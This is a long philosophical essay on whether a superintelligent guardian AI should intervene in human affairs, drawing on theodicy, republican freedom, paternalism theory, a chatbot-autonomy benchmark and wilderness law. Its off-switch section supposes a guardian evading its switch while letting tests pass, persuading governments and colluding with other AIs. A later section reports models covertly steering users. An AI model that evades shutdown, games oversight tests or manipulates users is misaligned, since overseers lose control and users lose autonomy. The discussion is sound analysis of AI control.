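A guardian that lets a civil war kill a million people has not killed them itself. Most people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, though philosophers disagree about why, and some deny that it is worse. James Rachels argued against the distinction in 1975 with two cases. In one, a man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. In the other, a man comes to do the same, finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the two men were equally bad.

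Even people who accept the distinction usually excuse a bystander because a rescue would be dangerous or exhausting, or might fail. A superintelligence that could end the war in an afternoon has none of these excuses and would need another, such as people's right to settle their own affairs. That right is a much better reason to stay out of a fight between two armies over who should govern than to allow the massacre of villagers who joined neither side.

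The guardian's promises also matter. Suppose a country scraps its air defences because the guardian promised to stop invasions. If bombers then come and the guardian does nothing, it is more like someone who removes a safety net than someone who never offered one.

Philosophers of religion have argued for centuries about a similar case, that of an all-knowing and all-powerful God who would foresee every atrocity and could stop it. In *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019), Sterba defends atheism and considers whether any greater good could justify God in permitting horrendous evils. He argues that anyone who can easily prevent the horrendous results of wrongdoing without violating anybody's rights should do so. His main model is a just state, which leaves its citizens free but still stops murderers. Big Think quotes his point that humans trying to do good are sometimes "stuck" with allowing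 some evil, but God never is.

Believers have several defences of God's inaction, and some of them would work for a guardian:

- **Freedom.** If God stopped every wrong, nobody would have any real responsibility. Sterba accepts this for trivial wrongs such as jumping a queue, but an assault also takes away the victim's freedom. The defence therefore transfers to a guardian only for minor harms. It is a poor excuse for ignoring a genocide.
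- **Regularity.** If miracles were common, people could not learn from experience or make plans. This transfers well, and it is close to Yudkowsky's argument for stable rules. But it favours predictable interventions, and a guardian could intervene often and still be predictable.
- **Compensation.** God can make up for suffering in an afterlife. A guardian cannot repay the dead.
- **Hidden reasons.** God may have good reasons that humans cannot understand. Believers who say this already take God to be perfectly good. People would still need to find out whether their guardian was good, and a faulty one could give the same excuse for every failure.
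- **No duties.** On some accounts, God is not the sort of being that has moral obligations. A guardian has a job, and its builders chose what the job would include.

A guardian also has excuses that God lacks. It can make mistakes, and it may be able to prevent some harms only by searching homes or using force, so it can have no good option. It might also have promised to hold back because people asked it to. That promise is a good excuse to give the people who asked for it, but a weaker one to give a child who is born under a tyranny forty years later and never agreed to anything.

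### Power that nobody uses

In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has great power over his wife, Nora, but denies her nothing and doesn't interfere with her choices. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that Nora is still not free, as Prospect's *Just freedom* explains. Pettit is the best-known modern defender of republicanism, a tradition going back to ancient Rome that defines freedom as the absence of domination. In his 1997 definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

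1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces it to respect the other's interests or opinions.
3. It can do so in choices that the other is in a position to make.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts it as interference to remove an option, attach a penalty to it, deceive a person about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. He gives the example of an employer who could sack a worker for expressing political views but chooses not to. The worker can speak, but only with the employer's permission. Pettit considers domination clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties such as speech, movement and association. Everyone must be able to enjoy these at once, so nobody has a basic liberty to invade a neighbour. A guardian that stops an invasion therefore takes away no basic liberty, but the same guardian could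 also silence a newspaper.

Critics say that this definition makes domination too easy to find. Any group of strangers could gang up on you, so perhaps everyone dominates everyone, and then nobody has much of a complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this the problem of "cheap domination". Pettit replies by distinguishing an agent that can interfere with you now from one that might exist someday. The agent must also know that it has the power, although its victim need not. By this standard, a guardian dominates nobody before it is built, but afterwards it dominates even people who have never heard of it.

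*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) applies Pettit's account to superintelligence. It starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if we are lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that we would still be pets even if our owners were kind. A dog may roam the house freely, but only as long as its owner allows. Similarly, a friendly AI with the power to interfere at will would make people unfree even if it always acted in their interests, because its benevolence would give them no control over it.

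Power is compatible with freedom only if people can contest it. A government has to justify its decisions to its citizens. If they are not convinced, they must be able to stop it, as a last resort by overthrowing it. Sparrow accepts that a friendly AI might ask people what they want and then do it. But most writers on superintelligence assume that such an AI could defeat any attempt to limit its power, in which case it would listen only because it wanted to.

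Pettit also proposes the eyeball test, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Sparrow thinks that people would fail this test with a superintelligence and would try to please it, as dogs try to please their owners. People seem likely to do this if the AI hands out favours, but less likely if it is a guardian that has done nothing for fifty years, when most of them might hardly think about it. Even then they might fail the test, because they could have good reason to fear the guardian without feeling afraid.

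In Pettit's account, people under a powerful agent have two reasons for concern: it might interfere, and it has power over them. A guardian's long record of restraint gives people less reason to expect interference, but the guardian still has the same power over them.

A guardian might also remove much domination. Without one, any government with enough nuclear weapons has power over everyone in range, and a small group with an engineered virus may too. Pettit supports having a state partly because it protects citizens from domination by one another, but he requires that citizens control the state. A republican could accept a guardian on the same terms if people had any way to control it.

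Niko Kolodny, the philosopher whom Pettit's paper answers, thinks that ranking below another person is the more serious evil. He holds that nobody can be inferior in this sense to a state or any other artificial body, so presumably people could not be inferior to an AI either. They could still be inferior to the humans who gave it orders.

### Would losing this freedom be so bad?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in numbered steps:

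1. Freedom is worth wanting.
2. If freedom is worth wanting, people should hope that nothing dominates them.
3. If people should hope that nothing dominates them, they should hope that a friendly superintelligence never exists.
4. So people should hope that a friendly superintelligence never exists.

Luck then replaces "a friendly superintelligence" with "God" in Sparrow's argument. God has more power than any AI, nobody could overthrow God, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. God's goodness does not help, because Sparrow has said benevolence is not enough. It would follow that we should not want God to exist. Luck thinks anyone who hopes there is a God, whether or not they believe in one, must reject one of the premises.

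Some people would accept the conclusion instead. In the Bible, Job complains that his accuser is also his judge, so he has nobody to appeal to. Some philosophers consider this a serious objection to any all-powerful ruler, however kind.

The comparison also leaves out that people can decide whether to build a guardian, whereas they have no say in whether God exists. Someone could be glad to live under a perfectly good God and still think it reckless to build a substitute, since an AI would only be as good as its engineers managed to make it. Luck admits to having no great confidence that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

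Luck then rejects the first premise, at least in its unqualified form, by comparing two futures. In both, superintelligence makes humanity rich, decadent and fearful, and people decide to attack any alien civilisation that might become a threat. In the first, the AI cannot act against human interests, so humans destroy or enslave all other intelligent life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests and stops the attacks. Luck considers the second future better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it, and concludes that we should want optimal freedom, meaning as much freedom as we can have while something can still stop us for the right reasons.

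This argument is persuasive, but it shows only that some things may matter more than freedom, not that people under a guardian are free. Sparrow partly agrees, allowing that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, provided they see this as a threat rather than a promise. The two philosophers mostly disagree about how much freedom matters. Luck's example also supports a much weaker AI than the one it describes. To save the aliens, the AI needs the power to stop an interstellar attack, but no power over what people say, whom they marry or how they vote.

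Luck's other example is parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents inevitably dominate their children to some extent, because removing all their power would also remove the care and intimacy that children need. She concludes that parents should dominate as little as they can. In a parallel debate about God's authority, Swan argues in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?* that parenthood is the wrong model for a relationship with mature, rational beings. Luck also recognises that children differ from adults, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. But parents' power over their children ends when the children grow up, and most proposals for guardians include no similar end to the guardian's power.

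### Could anyone check a guardian without disabling it?

In a passage that Luck quotes, Pettit wondered in 1997 whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the kind of republic he wanted. But such creatures would need checking too. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a favourable case, in which the AI has a narrow constitutional mandate and at least tries to fulfil it. Human institutions keep all other powers, must renew the mandate regularly, and have the legal right to suspend or dissolve the AI. Rost finds that the arrangement still fails Pettit's test, because a right to override the AI is useless if nobody can use it in practice. The usual republican remedies, replacing officials or redesigning institutions, do not help when the domination comes from the gap in ability between the AI and humans.

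Nobody could fine a guardian, whereas a government can fine the companies whose software already manages people. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that today's AI subjects its users to domination, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses where algorithms set workloads and cut paid hours, with no way for workers to object. A legislature could give those workers a right of appeal and fine any company that ignored it.

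Rost considers three reasons a superintelligence might accept correction. First, it might want to, either because its builders gave it that value or because it concluded on its own that keeping people's trust was wise. People would then depend on its continuing to want to, as pets depend on a kind owner. Second, it might be too weak to resist, but then it would hardly be a superintelligence. Third, its design might make resistance impossible however clever it was, but nobody has yet shown how to achieve this.

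If somebody built an off-switch that the guardian could not evade, whoever held the switch would gain power over everyone else. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that human control of an AI able to dominate humanity would concentrate power to an unparalleled degree. According to *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), when the limits built into an AI coerce people, whoever set those limits is the main coercer.

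Giving the switch to everyone raises another objection. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that if the people are strong enough to resist their government, they are also strong enough to dominate any individual. Pettit replies that a local council can make new plans for almost any situation, while the lifeguards it hires have only a few prepared responses, such as what to do when a current carries a swimmer out to sea. He likens citizens who vote, protest and go to court to the lifeguards, because they can restrain a government together but have no shared plan for persecuting one person.

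An off-switch fits this answer fairly well, because its holders can stop the guardian but cannot aim it at anyone. A government planning an invasion would still like to use the switch, so it matters how many holders must agree. Suppose ten governments hold one key each, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to stop a good guardian for bad reasons, independently of the others. If any one key is enough, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If all ten are needed, that chance is practically zero. But if each government also has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly protecting a bad guardian, requiring all ten keys lets a bad guardian survive about 40 per cent of the time. If any six keys are enough, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about three in a million, and the chance that a bad guardian survives is about six in 100,000.

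These figures are far too optimistic, because governments share allies, fears and sources of information. The guardian might be one of those sources, and it could persuade all ten governments at once.

Another approach is to make the guardian more like Pettit's lifeguards. It would have a short public list of responses, such as deflecting asteroids and disabling missiles in flight, and people could examine each one in advance. The triggers would have to be equally definite, because Pettit notes that even lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. But such a guardian would do nothing about a danger that nobody had thought to list, and a laboratory building a rival AI might well present one.

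The guardian would also have to be unable to break its limits. Sparrow says that freedom would require an AI that *could not* act against human interests, and questions whether a system with such fixed desires would be an agent at all. Luck answers that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. This seems right, but it does not fully meet Pettit's demand. Pettit's 2012 definition, which Luck quotes, counts interference as arbitrary when it is "uncontrolled by the person on the receiving end". If the founders fix the guardian's limits permanently, people born later are safer than they would be without those limits, but they have no more control over the guardian.

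Rost suggests that several superintelligences with different goals might check one another. This would work only as long as they did not join forces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "latent team", a group that is ready to act together although it has made no plan. In its example, a homeless man enters an upscale restaurant to use the toilet. Each of the wealthy diners can expect the others to support throwing him out, so together they dominate him. Superintelligences could probably come to such an understanding much faster than the diners could.

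People could also contest a guardian's decisions without being able to stop it. Pettit argues that when a state decides against some citizens, they should have good reason to think it was just tough luck and not due to anyone's hostility to them. A published threshold for intervention that applied equally to every country would help a guardian meet this standard, and so would a vote on where to set it. Pettit also wants citizens to be free to leave their state, but people could not leave a guardian that covered the whole planet and controlled access to space.

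Whether a decision could pass this test depends on the evidence. If the guardian destroyed an engineered virus, independent scientists could examine the samples and the laboratory's records. If it closed a laboratory that was building a rival AI, its justification might rest on a forecast that no human could follow. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot read because they lack the tools from reasoning that they could not understand even if they could see all of it. Better tools would help only with the first kind, and the guardian's most important decisions might rest on the second.

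Pettit asks only that people have enough protection to have no good reason for fear or deference, and social pressure can provide some of it where the law does not. A guardian with a short list of responses, public triggers and an off switch that six governments could use might leave speech, movement and association about as secure as they are in a decent democracy, provided that it could not escape those limits. People could test the switch every year, though each test would leave the world unguarded for a few hours. The tests would not expose a guardian that had found a way round the switch and wanted to keep its power, because it would let every test succeed.

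## Where does protection become paternalism?

Even a guardian with a working off-switch could be paternalistic, because paternalism, unlike domination, depends on why an agent uses its power over others rather than on how much power it has. A guardian that stops a murderer does what any police force does. If it stops a man from drinking himself to death, it acts as if it knew better than he does how he should live. Most of the proposals are meant to allow only the first kind of intervention, but loose wording could easily allow the second as well.

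### Mill, Dworkin and Feinberg

Modern debate about paternalism usually starts with John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). According to Mill's harm principle, society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, though it may argue or plead with people for their own good. Even harm to others does not always justify force. Someone who wins a job hurts the other applicants, but that is no reason to intervene.

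Mill considers a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may pull them back, because they do not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by may warn them but must then let them choose.

Mill exempted children from the principle, and whole societies he considered too "backward" to improve through free and equal discussion. He thought a despot could legitimately rule such a society to improve it. A superintelligence might put all of humanity in this category. People can improve by talking to one another, but they could hardly have an equal discussion with a guardian. Anyone who builds Mill's principle into a guardian should leave this exemption out.

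The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. X treats Y paternalistically, by doing something or by failing to do it, if three conditions hold:

1. X's act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. Y has not consented.
3. X's only reason is a belief that this will be good for Y, or will keep Y from becoming worse off.

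Y need not object, or even know. A hidden guardian could therefore be paternalistic for centuries without a single complaint.

Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, distinguished hard from soft paternalism. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that a hard paternalist would protect competent adults even from fully voluntary choices. A soft paternalist intervenes only when a choice is not voluntary enough, for example because someone forced it or because it rests on a factual mistake or muddled reasoning. Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism. The larger and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary a choice must be, so choosing a haircut requires less thought than choosing to take a drug that would erase your memory.

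A superintelligence could use soft paternalism, which sounds like a suitable rule for a guardian, to override nearly every serious choice. Compared with such a mind, everybody is mistaken about some fact that bears on any large decision, so the guardian could argue that nobody had really made the choice. Its founders could prevent this by requiring it to tell people what it knows and then let them decide, like the passer-by at the risky bridge. That would work only for dangers that people can understand once somebody explains them.

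Feinberg's account at least rules out justifying interference by saying that people will be grateful later. In Arneson's example, young adults take up smoking because it suits their self-image, although they know that older smokers tend to regret it. If their choice is voluntary enough now, a soft paternalist has no grounds for stopping them. A superintelligence could predict regret far better than any parent, but that would not entitle it to interfere.

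Arneson thinks Feinberg's position is too absolute. A seat-belt law hardly limits anyone's control over their life, and it may prevent a terrible injury. Arneson considers an absolute ban on hard paternalism fanatical when such slight interference can prevent so much harm. This is a good argument about any single law, but a guardian that made one small, helpful correction to each person's day would make about three trillion corrections a year, and Arneson's argument might support each of them taken alone.

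### Can humanity harm itself?

When a guardian stops someone from releasing a virus, it protects other people who have not consented to the risk. This is not paternalism, even if the guardian also saves the life of the person it stops, because Dworkin's third condition requires the guardian to act only for that person's good.

Suppose 90 per cent of the world's voters approve an experiment that will probably end poverty but has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. By blocking it, the guardian would overrule the majority about their own lives. This would be hard paternalism if the majority understood the odds and the guardian's only reason were their own good. But the guardian would also protect those who voted no, and about two billion children, from a risk that others chose for them. That reason is sufficient, and it isn't paternalistic. Mill observed that "self-government" really means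 the government of each person by all the rest. Similarly, when people speak of humanity harming itself, some people are nearly always harming others.

Harms that everyone contributes to are harder to classify. If people overuse antibiotics until none of them work, each person has helped cause the harm and also suffers from it. Many would welcome a limit that bound everyone, as fishing crews may welcome a quota. Arneson notes that a restriction is not paternalistic if it carries out people's own current judgement of what is good for them. The guardian would have to find out whether people wanted the limit, and those who did not could still object.

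In a rarer case, there may be no victim. Suppose every adult on Earth freely decides not to have children, and the last generation dies contentedly of old age. Feinberg called bad things that damage nobody's interests "free-floating evils", and he did not think they could justify restricting anyone. A guardian instructed only to prevent extinction might still force people to have children, though it would be neither protecting anyone from harm nor acting for the parents' good.

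### Three rules and eight cases

The founders of a guardian might draw the line in one of three places. Under an extinction rule, it would act only against harm that could end humanity. Under a harm rule, it would act against any grave harm to people who have not consented to it. Under an endorsement rule, it would act only in ways that most people would endorse. The table applies these rules to the eight test cases.

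| Case | Extinction rule | Harm rule | Endorsement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Acts only if nobody might survive | Acts | Acts |
| Engineered pandemic | Acts only if nobody might survive | Acts | Acts |
| Nuclear war | Probably stays out | Acts | Acts |
| Civil war | Stays out | Acts | Depends on whose views count |
| Tyranny in one country | Stays out | Acts | Depends on whose views count |
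| Child refused treatment | Stays out | Acts | Depends on whose views count |
| Request for a cancer cure | Refuses | Supplies it | Supplies it |
| Laboratory building a rival AI | Acts if the rival might end humanity | Acts if the rival endangers others | Depends on whether most people prefer the rival |
| **What seems intolerable** | It could watch a genocide and do nothing | It could police every home on Earth | It could abandon or suppress an unpopular minority |

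The extinction rule leaves the most decisions to people, but a guardian that followed it strictly would let an asteroid kill seven billion people if a billion would survive. This is a strange place to set the limit. Deflecting the asteroid would interfere with nobody, so respect for freedom gives no reason to hold back.

The harm rule resembles Mill's principle but requires much more. Mill thought people should normally answer for the harm they do, and only exceptionally for harm they fail to prevent. Under the harm rule, preventing harm is the guardian's sole purpose. Every murder and every beating of a child counts as grave harm to someone who has not consented, so the result would be close to Yudkowsky's Sysop. Mill also warned that the power to prevent crime is easier to abuse than the power to punish it, because almost any free act can look like a step towards some offence.

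The endorsement rule has some support from contractualism, the theory that a rule is justified if everyone would agree to it under suitable conditions. Dworkin gives the example of short-term interventions against suicide. People know they are prone to depression, so they might all agree in advance to let others stop them for long enough to find out whether they are ill. But the endorsement rule requires agreement only from most people, so it removes the veto that contractualism gives a minority.

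It also matters whose votes count. If a civil war breaks out in a country of 50 million, a global vote would let outsiders, who outnumber the citizens by about 160 to one, decide how the war ends. A national vote might repeat the quarrel that started it. Under a tyranny, nobody can safely answer a poll. Parents who refuse treatment for their child might win a vote in their own congregation but lose one everywhere else.

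The founders could require the guardian to satisfy both the harm rule and the endorsement rule before acting. It would still deflect the asteroid, stop the nuclear war and supply the cure. It would not police every home if most people objected, and no majority could use it to suppress a harmless religion. But a majority could still stop it from rescuing people they disliked. The founders could remove that veto in cases of genocide, but the guardian could then overrule most of humanity.

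### Minorities and children in a society left alone

A guardian that leaves a society alone does not restrain the people who hold power within it. Political theorists call the weaker members of a minority group its internal minorities. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, lists women, children, LGBTQ+ people, members of lower castes and people on low incomes among those such a group may oppress.

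One response is to let each group live as it likes, provided its members can leave. The philosopher Robert Nozick developed this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that any one society could be best for people as different as Socrates, Picasso, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball manager Casey Stengel. He proposed a framework in which people could found, join and leave communities of any kind. A community could censor books, restrict sexual behaviour or make everyone share their income, as long as it forced nobody to join. A central authority would stop communities from invading one another, settle disputes they could not settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave.

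A guardian could be that central authority. Nozick admitted he had nothing special to add on how people should control an authority strong enough for the job, and controlling a guardian is the hardest part of having one.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas is also willing to leave illiberal groups alone. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, he describes a free society as a collection of overlapping jurisdictions with no overall ruler. Minority groups get no special rights, but they may run themselves illiberally, and members who dislike this can leave. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, a 2003 review of the book in *Policy*, warns that without effective ways to leave, the archipelago could become a "mosaic of tyrannies". Kukathas quotes this phrase himself and tries to answer the objection.

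The right to leave may be of little use to someone with no money, no schooling and nowhere to go. Baccarini and Perhat argue in *Living According to Conscience* that people need the capability to get out and live elsewhere, as well as the freedom to go. Nozick recognised that it is more reasonable to tell people "don't join" than "leave", since long-standing members have friends and roots. He suggested that people could sign contracts entitling them to compensation if their community changed its character. That would help people who choose a community as adults, but not those who grow up in one.

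People who leave a community also need somewhere to go. If every community on Earth closed its borders, a guardian could escort a woman out of a sect but could not give her a home without making another community admit her.

Mill discussed a similar case, the Mormons who had settled in Utah. He strongly disapproved of their polygamy but opposed sending an expedition to end it. He argued that they should be left alone as long as they attacked nobody, let unhappy members leave, and those who suffered under their laws did not ask outsiders for help. This last condition is a poor guide to the tyranny among the test cases, where subjects cannot ask safely. A guardian might overhear a prisoner begging for help alone in a cell, and Mill does not say how many such pleas would be enough.

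Children are the hardest problem for all these theories, because they did not choose their community and cannot easily leave it. Nozick thought somebody must make sure children learn about other ways of life, but saw that a strict community might not want its young people to hear of a sexually freer one a hundred miles away. He left the problem open. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* adds that parents in isolated communities might neglect education so badly that their children could not function anywhere else.

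International law contains the same conflict. In *Culture Childhood and Rights*, Freeman (2019) points out that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to abolish traditional practices that damage children's health, but also guarantees minority and indigenous children a right to their culture. Freeman asks whether an entire community can be wrong. A guardian following the harm rule would have to answer that question repeatedly.

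Intervention seems fairly clearly justified when parents refuse treatment for their child. Mill held that people may do as they like in their own affairs but not when they act for someone else, and he complained that parents treated their children almost as parts of themselves. *Policy*'s reviewer, who generally favours little regulation, would also intervene when a group denies medical care to children. The parents' faith may be sincere, but the child has not yet adopted it and could die before being able to.

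Deciding who should step in is harder. If the guardian overrules the local courts in this case, parents everywhere will ask what else it might overrule. It could instead guarantee a few conditions that make it possible to leave a community. Mill wanted the state to require education without providing it, and to check the results through public examinations confined to facts and science. A guardian could similarly check that every child of twelve can read, knows that other communities exist and knows how to reach one. Some communities would see even that as an attack on their way of life. The check would also come too late for a child who needs treatment at six.

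### May a guardian refuse a cure?

Help that people ask for overrides nobody, so it raises a different problem. Mill gave three reasons why a government might still refuse to provide it. People usually manage their own business better than officials do. Even when they manage it worse, they develop their judgement by doing it, which is one reason for having juries. And each new function adds to the government's power and turns ambitious people into its hangers-on, especially if the government does the work well.

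Mill gave three reasons for limiting government interference even when it is meant to help people. The first, that individuals usually do things better than government, fails for a superintelligence, which would be far better than people at finding cures. The second, that people develop their abilities by doing things themselves, still applies, because a society that gave up medical research might lose the habit of solving problems. Mill thought the third, the danger of adding unnecessarily to government's power, was the strongest. It applies with even more force to a guardian, which could take over far more functions than any government has.

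A guardian might also refuse to share a life-extending drug because it is unsure whether much longer lives would be good for people, or whether that is its decision to make. The same drug that saved a grandmother would also keep a dictator in office longer, and detailed knowledge of how cells grow might help somebody design a weapon.

A guardian that withheld cures for major diseases would let millions of people die every year. Cancer kills ten million people a year, more than 27,000 a day. Diseases of the heart and blood vessels kill nearly twice as many, and tuberculosis and malaria together kill almost two million. If the guardian's threshold for catastrophe were two million expected deaths, withholding a cancer cure would allow five times that many every year. If the guardian also shut down an experiment because the expected death toll was eight million, patients could reasonably ask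 why their deaths mattered less.

Suppose human researchers would need another 20 years to find the cure. Refusal would then cost about 200 million lives. If the guardian's only reason were the fear that its help might lead to the death of all eight billion people, refusing would save lives on balance only if helping raised the chance of that disaster by more than

200 million / 8 billion = 2.5 percentage points.

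One drug seems very unlikely to do that, though a permanent habit of asking the guardian for everything might. If the guardian also took future generations into account, it could justify refusing almost any request.

The argument from self-reliance also has an unfair side, because some people die waiting so that the survivors can become more capable.

Refusing to help may itself be paternalistic if it interferes with someone, because Dworkin's definition covers omissions. Dworkin describes a father who doubts a child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, so perhaps nobody has interfered with the child. Similarly, people may have no claim to what a guardian knows. But a guardian that also shuts down rival AIs has closed off what may be the only other quick route to a cure. Its refusal is then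 more like interference, as it would be if a doctor banned all other doctors from practising and then refused to see patients.

As a compromise, Mill suggested that governments collect what people learn from their own experiments and pass it on. A guardian could similarly tell cancer researchers which approaches had already failed elsewhere. Humans would still do the research and would finish sooner, but this would save far fewer people than providing the cure. The case for withholding the cure looks weak. There is a better case for refusing to run hospitals, because people can do that themselves.

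People might also ask the guardian to make every decision for them. Mill would have it refuse. He argued that nobody can validly sell themselves into slavery, because a person cannot use their freedom to give up all future freedom. Nozick thought a free system would allow such a sale, but he added that people may choose some things for themselves that nobody else may choose for them. On either view, a parliament could not give the guardian control of its citizens' lives by majority vote.

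### Banning changes to human beings

To keep the people in a reserve biologically human, a guardian would have to stop any adult who wanted an implant to improve their memory, and any surgeon willing to fit it. Mill held that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign."

A defender of the ban could give several reasons for it. If it is meant to protect people from choices they might regret, it is hard paternalism whenever they understand what they are choosing. If it is meant to protect everyone else, it is not paternalistic. Some changes might be dangerous to others, such as one that made people immune to a virus they could then release, but this would justify banning only those changes, not a harmless improvement to someone's hearing. If the ban is meant to keep humanity as it is for its own sake, it restricts living people to prevent what may be a free-floating evil, meaning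 something bad that wrongs no one.

Altered people could also put pressure on everybody else. If half of a city's lawyers had an operation that let them sleep only two hours a night, the others might feel forced to have it too. This pressure is a real burden, but Mill would probably treat it like the disappointment of losing a competition. A city could limit working hours instead of having a guardian police people's bodies.

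Parents who want to alter an embryo are choosing for someone else, so Mill's principle gives them much less protection. Nozick imagined a "genetic supermarket" that would meet parents' individual requests within certain moral limits. He thought its great virtue was that no central authority would fix what future people are like. A guardian that banned all such changes would be such an authority, even though it would be choosing to keep people as they are now.

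Feinberg's scale suggests a milder rule for adults. The more drastic and permanent the change, the more certain the guardian should be that the person understands it and is not acting under pressure. The guardian might require a waiting period and a trial with a removable implant. It should not rely on whether the person will approve afterwards, because some changes could make people approve of anything.

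Those who want to change could also leave the reserve. This would make the ban more like one of Nozick's community rules, but people born on Earth never agreed to the rule, and they might have to give up their families and their planet to escape it.

### How today's AI models treat users' choices

No guardian exists to test, but researchers have begun to measure whether chatbots respect people's control over their own decisions. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests six kinds of behaviour. For each, an AI model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers used automatic scoring and sorting to pick 500 good and varied ones. They sent these to 25 models from five developers. Another AI model graded each reply by deducting points from a maximum of ten.

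| Behaviour | What a model should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Accept a user's unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Decline to make a major life decision for a user who asks it to | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guide a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
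| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become a user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for a crucial missing fact | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models did best overall, and they scored 59.5 per cent for leaving important decisions to users, compared with 17.8 per cent for xAI's. But they did worst at accepting unusual values, scoring 25.1 per cent, compared with 56.2 per cent for Meta's. A system can therefore be reluctant to decide for people and still push them towards conventional aims. If that push amounted to interference, Dworkin would call it strong paternalism, because it concerns people's ends and not just their means.

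The scores also depend on a disputed idea of what supports human agency. An exhausted user who asks a chatbot to choose between two jobs has made a decision of a kind, but a model gets a high score for refusing to choose. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some users may reasonably prefer lower-scoring assistants.

To check the grading, 468 people assessed 900 of the replies. The AI grader's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Individual people's agreement with the average of the other people was 0.32. The grader was closer to the typical opinion than most individuals were, but people disagreed a good deal about what respect for a user's agency looks like.

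Later work examines real conversations and subtler influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes chats, some with more than 200 exchanges, in which an AI told users what they "should" and "must" do about money, dating, drugs and careers. The users kept asking for its permission and often adopted its standards. *Advising or Convincing?* (November 2026) reports that language models covertly steer their advice towards their own opinions. A guardian that did this could influence an election without breaking any rule against force. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) warns that if many people take personal questions to the same few systems, they may come to judge alike. The paper calls for research into the effects on their autonomy and competence.

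Designers have not settled how much a model should push back against users. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) describes how vulnerable users may come to harm if a model does as they ask, but may lose trust in it if it overrides them. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes letting users choose how much the model challenges them, see its reasons and overrule it. The paper concedes that this does not remove all paternalism. The proposal also depends on a working override, which people guarded by a superintelligence might not have.

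This is very weak evidence about guardians. The messages in *HumanAgencyBench* came from imaginary users, were all in English and allowed only one reply each. A chatbot that gives bossy advice can't stop anyone from ignoring it, so we can infer little from its behaviour about what a system would do if it could disable an army or close a laboratory. The scores were also unstable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 per cent for keeping social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models that followed scored between 12 and 24 per cent. If an update changed a guardian this much, people might not find out until it next had a reason to act.

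## What happens when people try to leave wilderness alone?

Nobody has lived under a guardian, but park managers have long had overwhelming power over wild places and orders to use it as little as possible. Some followed those orders for decades before intervening. Wolves and forests differ from people in important ways, but the managers' reasons for intervening could also apply to a guardian.

### The Wilderness Act

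Around 1960, American conservationists disagreed about how to treat wildlife in national parks. *Is Bringing New Wolves to Isle Royale National Park "Restocking the Zoo"?* (Mihell, 2018) recounts that the biologist A. Starker Leopold wanted the parks to recreate "a reasonable illusion of primitive America". The wilderness campaigner Howard Zahniser replied that people should be "guardians, not gardeners". Zahniser became the main author of the US *Wilderness Act* (1964), probably the strictest legal model of restraint.

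The Wilderness Act defines wilderness as a place where "the earth and its community of life are untrammeled by man". A trammel is a net or a hobble for a horse, so "untrammeled" means unrestrained, though many readers take it to mean untouched. A forest that loggers cut down a century ago can be untrammeled if nobody now controls what grows there. By this standard, a guardian could save a society from a plague and still count as leaving it alone, if it did not go on steering the survivors.

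Section 4(c) of the Wilderness Act bans temporary roads, motor vehicles, motorised equipment, aircraft landings and structures in wilderness areas. Managers may make exceptions only "as necessary to meet minimum requirements for the administration of the area", including in emergencies that threaten people's health or safety. A separate clause lets them control fire, insects and disease.

Before using an exception, managers complete a written analysis. Wilderness Connect's *Minimum Requirements Analysis Framework Instructions* (2025) set out how to do it:

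1. Describe the problem without naming a solution. "Bighorn sheep population decline" is a good title, but "bighorn sheep collaring" assumes the answer.
2. Ask whether anyone could solve the problem from outside the wilderness. If so, stop.
3. Look for a reason to act. It must be a threat to the area's wilderness character, an existing legal right, a special provision of wilderness law or a requirement of another federal law. If there is none, stop.
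4. Divide the job into parts. A helicopter may have to carry in heavy equipment, but the workers can still walk.
5. List the workable alternatives, usually including doing nothing.
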